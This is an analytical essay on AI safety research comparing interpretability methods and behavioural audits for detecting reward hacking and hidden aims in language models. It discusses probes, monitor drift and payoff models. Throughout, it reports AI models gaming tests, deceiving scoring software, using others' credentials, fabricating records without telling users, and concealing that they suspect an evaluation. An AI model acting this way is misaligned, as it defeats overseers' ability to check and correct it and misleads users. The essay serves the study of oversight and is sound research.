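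The new runs succeeded in the sense that the model's programs did not overwrite the tests. That evidence is sound because the researchers could label hacks directly. But the probe was no longer trustworthy, since it gave systematically lower scores to the trained model than to the original. If it later gave a clean reading on a task where nobody could label the hacks, that reading would be much weaker evidence than it would have been before training. Wong and colleagues also worry that such drift could disrupt other interpretability tools without showing up in the model's answers.

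A monitor kept out of training is not automatically a safe backup either. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge that set the penalties fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that the model had never trained against fell by between 30% and 34%. Developers would therefore overestimate the safety of their system if they multiplied the miss rates of several similar judges as if the judges' errors were independent.

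Larger penalties suppressed hacking more effectively (a correlation of −0.65) but also caused more drift, though this second relationship was fairly weak (−0.24). In 40% of runs with the largest penalties, which were scaled to the monitor's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them eliminated the probe's drift, but in some runs the model still hacked in ways the probe had been unable to detect from the start.

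Hacking fell when the researchers improved the design by replacing some hard problems with easier ones, lowering the monitors' thresholds and using a stronger judge. In a medical task, where the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes brought the hacking rate down to that of a model trained without the loophole. None of the interventions fully stopped hacking without reducing performance. The study used one small model that wrote no reasoning, and loopholes the researchers had defined in advance, so it is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it would go wrong in a frontier laboratory.

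### Goodfire's case for training on internal signals

Goodfire's researchers think these risks are manageable and that the benefits are large. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, add a penalty based on a model's activations to its ordinary training objective:

L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ).

θ stands for the model's weights, R is the loss on the task, ω measures how far the model breaks a rule about some concept, and λ sets how much the rule matters. The rule can forbid the model from expressing a concept, as when a probe for reward hacking scores its answers, or from relying on one. A model that screens job applicants may recognise an applicant's gender but should not base its score on it. Researchers can measure this reliance by replacing the part of the activation that represents gender with the same part from another applicant,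 and penalise any change in the score.

A reliance rule is closer to a goal estimate than a rule about expression is, because it concerns what drives the decision. In Pando, this was also the more useful thing to measure.

For rules about expression, an important design choice is how the penalty reaches the weights. If q is the probe's score for an answer τ, π is the model's probability of giving that answer, and ρ turns the score into a cost, the gradient for a single score has two parts:

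∇ω = E[ρ(q) ∇log π(τ)] + E[ρ′(q) ∇q].

The first part changes which answers the model gives. The second changes the score a given answer receives, so it can lower the penalty without improving the answers. Developers can detach the score, which is the researchers' term for leaving out the second part.

Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models solved mathematics puzzles with access to an answer file they had been told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to look almost every time. A penalty from a reward-hacking probe cut this to nearly zero, and the effect carried over to chess puzzles, where the model without the penalty looked 99% of the time and the model with it looked less than 1% of the time. In another experiment, a reliance rule reduced sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters while preserving their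 general abilities. The preference data taught sycophancy only in aggregate, so developers could not have fixed the problem by deleting a few bad examples, and methods that changed only the data or the loss failed.

Fel and colleagues also checked what happened to the monitors, and they distinguish five levels of monitoring: reusing the original probe, fitting a new linear probe at the same layer, fitting a nonlinear one there, looking at another layer, and using a different model to judge the inputs or outputs. The levels matter because a concept that one detector can't find may still be present. In an image classifier, the researchers used an existing method to erase information about the picture's background from one layer. The original probe then scored 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. An auditor who stopped after the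 first two probes would have wrongly reported that the information was gone.

In most of their settings, a newly fitted linear probe could detect the concept after training, and the original probe remained largely reliable if the score was detached. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the drift that Wong and colleagues observed under ordinary reward penalties. The models, probes, tasks and sources of activations all differed. Wong and colleagues applied their probes to the model as it changed. In Goodfire's work on harmful answers, the best results came from a direction in a frozen copy of the original model, which was run on the text that the trained model produced. A frozen copy can't drift, but the direction may still misclassify answers unlike those used to find it.

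It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Goodfire tested it on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, and is betting that larger models represent concepts more cleanly. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the work could be a breakthrough, depending partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of finding and interpreting the right patterns. Neither study involved a system that was trying to hide an aim. All the pressure on the probes came from training, so the results bear on only half of the fifth premise.

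### Watching the model or training it

Developers who only observe keep their monitor independent of training, but when the coding model triggers an alarm, they still have to find and fix the cause, such as a gap in the tests. If they just made small changes and reran the audit until the model passed, they would be slowly optimizing the model to pass the audit. A model that keeps its hidden objective through ten rounds, with a 10% chance of passing each time, has a 65% chance of passing at least once.

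Training on a probe seems not worth doing when the problem is already visible in the output. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small experiment on a half-billion-parameter model, probes detected hacking almost perfectly but added almost nothing to a simple check of the answers, because the hack was a value copied from the prompt. In such cases, developers can train against the simple check and use the probe only for observation.

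Researchers can also use a probe after training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes steering a model's activations only when the score for reward hacking passes a threshold. Directions taken from coding tasks also reduced hacking in tasks written in ordinary language. Steering corrects the model without changing its weights, so training cannot optimize against the probe.

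Training on internal signals is most useful where good labels are scarce or expensive. In earlier work, Goodfire used probe scores as the reward for correcting a model's false statements, which replaced much costly fact-checking. But a shortage of labels also makes it harder to tell whether the probe still works, because fitting a new one requires fresh, correctly labelled examples. If the developers of the coding model have a complete test suite, they can label new hacks and refit the probe, though they could also have trained on the suite instead. If they don't, a clean reading could mean either that the model has stopped hacking or that the probe has stopped detecting the hacks, and they would have to rely on what reviewers find in a sample of the programs.

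## Whether one investment pays off in both cases

An imperfect estimate of what a model pursues is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs to produce. An adversarial failure could be so damaging that even a small chance of preventing one might justify the expense. If the same work also helped with statistical failure, that would be a further benefit.

### A payoff model

Suppose a proxy is going to fail. Let p be the chance that the failure is adversarial, L_a the loss if it is, and L_s the loss if it is statistical. Let d_a and d_s be the shares of those losses that goal estimates avert, counting only what ordinary behavioural tests would have missed, and let c be the cost. The investment pays if

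(1 − p)·d_s·L_s + p·d_a·L_a > c.

The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let the cost be 1. For the coding model, a statistical failure might mean weeks of repairing bad programs, so let L_s be 10. An adversarial failure might mean a deliberate flaw in software that thousands of companies run, so let L_a be 1,000. If goal estimates avert 5% of the statistical loss and 2% of the adversarial loss, the condition becomes

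0.5(1 − p) + 20p > 1,

and the investment pays once p exceeds 0.5/19.5, or about 2.6%.

At that point, the benefits of guarding against the two kinds of failure are almost equal, at 0.49 for statistical failure and 0.51 for adversarial failure. The adversarial benefit alone would justify the investment only if p exceeded 5%, and the statistical benefit alone could never justify it, because 0.5(1 − p) can't reach 1.

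The formula also assumes the proxy is certain to fail. If the chance of any failure is only one half, the benefits halve and the threshold rises to 7.7%. If goal estimates avert 1% of the adversarial loss instead of 2%, the threshold rises to 5.3%. Existing experiments measure how often an auditor finds a planted flaw, not how much loss that prevents, so they don't show whether 1% or 2% is more accurate. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what the decision depends on than for making the decision.

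### When a clean result makes things worse

So far, the model treats a failed audit as harmless. But suppose the coding model passes an audit and its developers then stop reviewing its programs. If it does have a hidden aim, they are now worse off than if they had never run the audit. Let r be the share of L_a that this false reassurance adds. The adversarial benefit becomes p·(d_a − r)·L_a, and the threshold rises quickly:

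| Share of the adversarial loss added, r | The investment pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 5.3% |
| 0.015 | 11.1% |
| 0.02 | never |

At r = 0.02, the harm cancels the benefit in adversarial cases, and the statistical benefit alone doesn't cover the cost. When r is higher, goal estimates do net harm in adversarial cases, so the investment gets worse as p rises.

Weak audits are the most exposed to this. Suppose an audit catches a share s of the hidden aims that behavioural tests miss. Each catch averts a share y of L_a, and each miss leads people to relax safeguards, which adds a share x. Then

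d_a = s·y and r = (1 − s)·x.

If s is 10% and y is 20%, d_a is 0.02, and the gain disappears if relaxing safeguards adds 2.2% of L_a per miss. If s is 60% and y is still 20%, relaxing safeguards would have to add 30% of L_a per miss to cancel the gain.

A method can test well and still give false reassurance. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

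Training mistakes can have the same effect. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which training put pressure on the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of Claude models. Redwood warns that developers might then see a model misbehave and wrongly conclude that the misbehavior was accidental, because the model's reasoning looked innocent. If developers use such a model to start off the reasoning of later models, the later models may inherit part of the problem. Redwood also points out that Anthropic's risk report relies little on written reasoning, which limits the harm in that case.

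Developers could keep r close to zero by adopting a rule that a clean audit never justifies removing another safeguard. But they could then never save money by dropping safeguards that a sound model doesn't need, and the formula leaves out this saving.

### What the evidence suggests for each quantity

The evidence on p is thin. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the software that scored them, so adversarial failure does occur, but the evaluation had instructed them to hack. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents. More recently, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reported that audits had caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These models were apparently still trying to finish their work, so it isn't obvious whether their failures were statistical or adversarial. The answer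 may also change during training. The models that Beigi and colleagues trained called their hacks correct at first, but by the end they recognized that the hacks were wrong.

Nobody has evidence on L_a either, and the ratio of 100 between the two losses is a guess. If an adversarial failure could cause a loss ten times as large as assumed, goal estimates would need to avert only 0.2% of it for the same benefit. But a larger L_a also magnifies the harm from false reassurance, so for very large losses the decision depends almost entirely on whether d_a is greater than r.

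The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability, which uses simple methods for studying a model's internals to address specific safety problems. That is far fewer people than the leading AI companies employ. But headcount understates the cost of this work because it leaves out computing and any delay to a release, which could easily cost a company more than the researchers' salaries.

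The share d_s is probably small wherever developers can check the intended goal directly, because held-out tests and early stopping already prevent much of the loss. Internal evidence could still be quicker. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that the company says can detect it in real time and at scale. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be valuable.

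For d_a, Pando found a gain of a few percentage points from the best internal method, while in AuditBench the internal tools slightly reduced the auditor's performance on the models with the most thorough concealment training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. Its tool uses two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation matches the original. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was in an evaluation but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. Agents with the tool also outperformed the baselines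 on a benchmark where an agent investigates a deliberately misaligned model.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit for ordinary behaviour. The results are compatible because an unspoken suspicion, like a planted secret, does not appear in the transcript. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the independent checks matter.

### How good the behavioural tests are

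Because d_a and d_s count only what behavioural tests miss, goal estimates have more room to help when those tests are poor. OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at spotting artificial details in a test, such as inconsistent responses from a simulated tool. Models can spot such details even in replays of real conversations.

Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in Codex, the company's programming tool. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

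The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material. This resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured.

A test that makes models look worse than they are wastes effort, but it doesn't give false reassurance. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them. The sample is small, and the researchers could only roughly match test cases with real ones. Their explanation comes from the models' written reasoning, with no evidence from inside the models, so their method works only while models write down what they suspect.

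### Whether it is the same work

Some of the same tools and data help against both kinds of failure. A probe for reward hacking can score the coding model's programs during training and after release. An auditing agent can investigate a sudden rise in that score as readily as a suspicion of hidden aims. Saved checkpoints let researchers trace how a habit developed and compare a finished model with earlier versions to look for something it conceals.

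The demands on these tools differ, however. Forecasting drift requires frequent measurement. The PRIME score gave about 40 training steps of notice, so developers who measured it every 50 steps could miss the whole warning period. A monitor that runs this often has to be automatic and use little compute. Some errors are acceptable, because another reading follows soon and developers can check an alarm with extra tests.

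Finding concealment requires evidence that stays reliable even when training or the system itself tends to distort it. One thorough investigation is more useful for this than hundreds of quick readings, because a model that hides its aim on one generic prompt will probably hide it on the next. The investigator has to vary the situation until something reveals the aim.

OpenAI's methods show the same split, even though they rely mainly on behaviour. During reinforcement learning, the company tracks signs of misalignment across training steps and can use them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Separately, it gives auditing agents a lot of compute to alter tasks and environments, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. The company turns some of the auditors' findings into fixed tests, so the compute-heavy audits do improve the routine checks.

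The two uses can also conflict. The quickest way to use a reward-hacking probe against statistical failure is to train on its score, but Wong and colleagues found that this can make the probe unreliable. Developers who did this could reduce statistical failure but damage a probe they might need against adversarial failure.

The value of the shared work depends on how the cost is divided. Under the same illustrative figures, if half the cost is shared, a quarter is specific to drift and a quarter to concealment, an effort aimed only at concealment costs 0.75 and is worthwhile once p exceeds 3.75%. Adding the work on drift costs another 0.25 and brings in 0.5(1 − p), which is worthwhile unless more than half of failures are adversarial. If nothing is shared and each effort costs 0.5, the concealment work is worthwhile above 2.5%, while the drift work at best breaks even. With these numbers,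 studying goals to prevent statistical failure makes sense mainly for developers who are already funding a search for hidden aims.

### What the laboratories have chosen

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In its December 2025 post, the team announced a turn to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It was disappointed with progress toward its earlier goal, including its own work, and found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps in complex environments. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had predicted that classifiers built on them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong.

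The team now chooses a task with a measurable result and starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's reasoning. It develops more complex methods only if those fail. In effect, the team measures d_s or d_a before committing much of c.

The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action. Lindsey's team computed a direction for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple direction. Steering a model this way could in principle cause misbehaviour as well as reveal it, and DeepMind considers ruling out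 such side effects a core difficulty in this kind of work. If the 8% figure is right, the internal evidence showed that the behavioural tests had been falsely reassuring.

In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that the team gave up too much by demanding visible impact within ten years. The critic says this steers researchers away from deep discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter answers that most progress comes from incremental work, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI without a complete theory of intelligence. The formula above favors incremental work by construction, because it counts only losses averted by a known method and leaves out what the research might make possible later.

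In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Amer (2026) supports the pragmatic turn but objects that DeepMind never explains how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking the real aim. DeepMind's tasks are proxies for success on future, more capable models. DeepMind acknowledges that Goodhart's law applies to these tasks and recommends regularly looking for ways they could mislead.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team once focused on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science.

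Lindsey's main argument for urgency is that behavioural evidence is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads a model's output will catch less if the model writes down less of what it is doing.

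That is a good reason to expect more room for internal methods, but it doesn't make them more accurate. That reason would also be weaker if developers could keep written reasoning informative, for example by avoiding the accidental training pressure that Redwood described.

### The objection that other methods do it better

In 2023, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, and applied this objection above all to deception. It placed the field at level 2 of Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability and argued that only levels 7 and 8 would offer any help against deceptive models. It argued that labelling a network's parts would not be enough, because the labels would not show whether the whole system was dangerous. It also observed that researchers usually discovered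 a phenomenon through behaviour and explained it with interpretability afterwards. If DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a model, the author expected ordinary prompting to deserve most of the credit.

Much of this has held up. The best tools in AuditBench were behavioural, and rerunning an edited record explained more of what Claude Mythos 5 had done than any internal tool did. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, concludes that attempts to use maps of features for practical work such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods.

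The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems. METR worked out the agents' motives from their messages and reasoning, but *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that nobody seems to have tried any other method. The words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or, by Henry's reading, in OpenAI's 51-page report, and METR could not run the main model involved. The incident therefore doesn't show whether internal evidence would have helped, though it does show that a behavioural safeguard would have been useful. According to OpenAI, the monitoring of written reasoning it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time.

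Test awareness is the best counterexample to the 2023 argument. Developers can try to hide the signs of a test by making it more realistic, but DeepMind doubts that this will work in the long term. Steering, which changes the model's activations directly, has different weaknesses. The 2023 author questioned whether steering counts as interpretability, and DeepMind agrees that its new programme is broader than classic interpretability. For a developer deciding what to fund, the label matters less than whether the method needs access to the model's internals, as steering does.

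*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability research against behavioural methods, which don't require the same extra work. It argues that under this comparison, the projects that survive are those that beat a metric, whether or not they produce any understanding. The comparison is fair for a decision about the next model, because a developer has to do the extra work. Over a longer period, the objection has some force. For instance, if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, the years of research that led to that finding could make future audits much easier, and a comparison on present tasks would have missed that benefit.

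One argument from the 2023 post remains largely unanswered. The post quotes Hubinger's point that a deceptive system need not be thinking about deception, just as a cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. A coding model that would sabotage a payment system might have no trace of that intention in its activations while it sorts lists, so even a perfect reading of them would find nothing. Auditors would have to put the model in a convincing version of the payment-system situation before they could detect the intention in its activations. Building that situation is behavioural work, of the kind OpenAI's auditing agents already do, and it gets harder as models become better at recognising tests.
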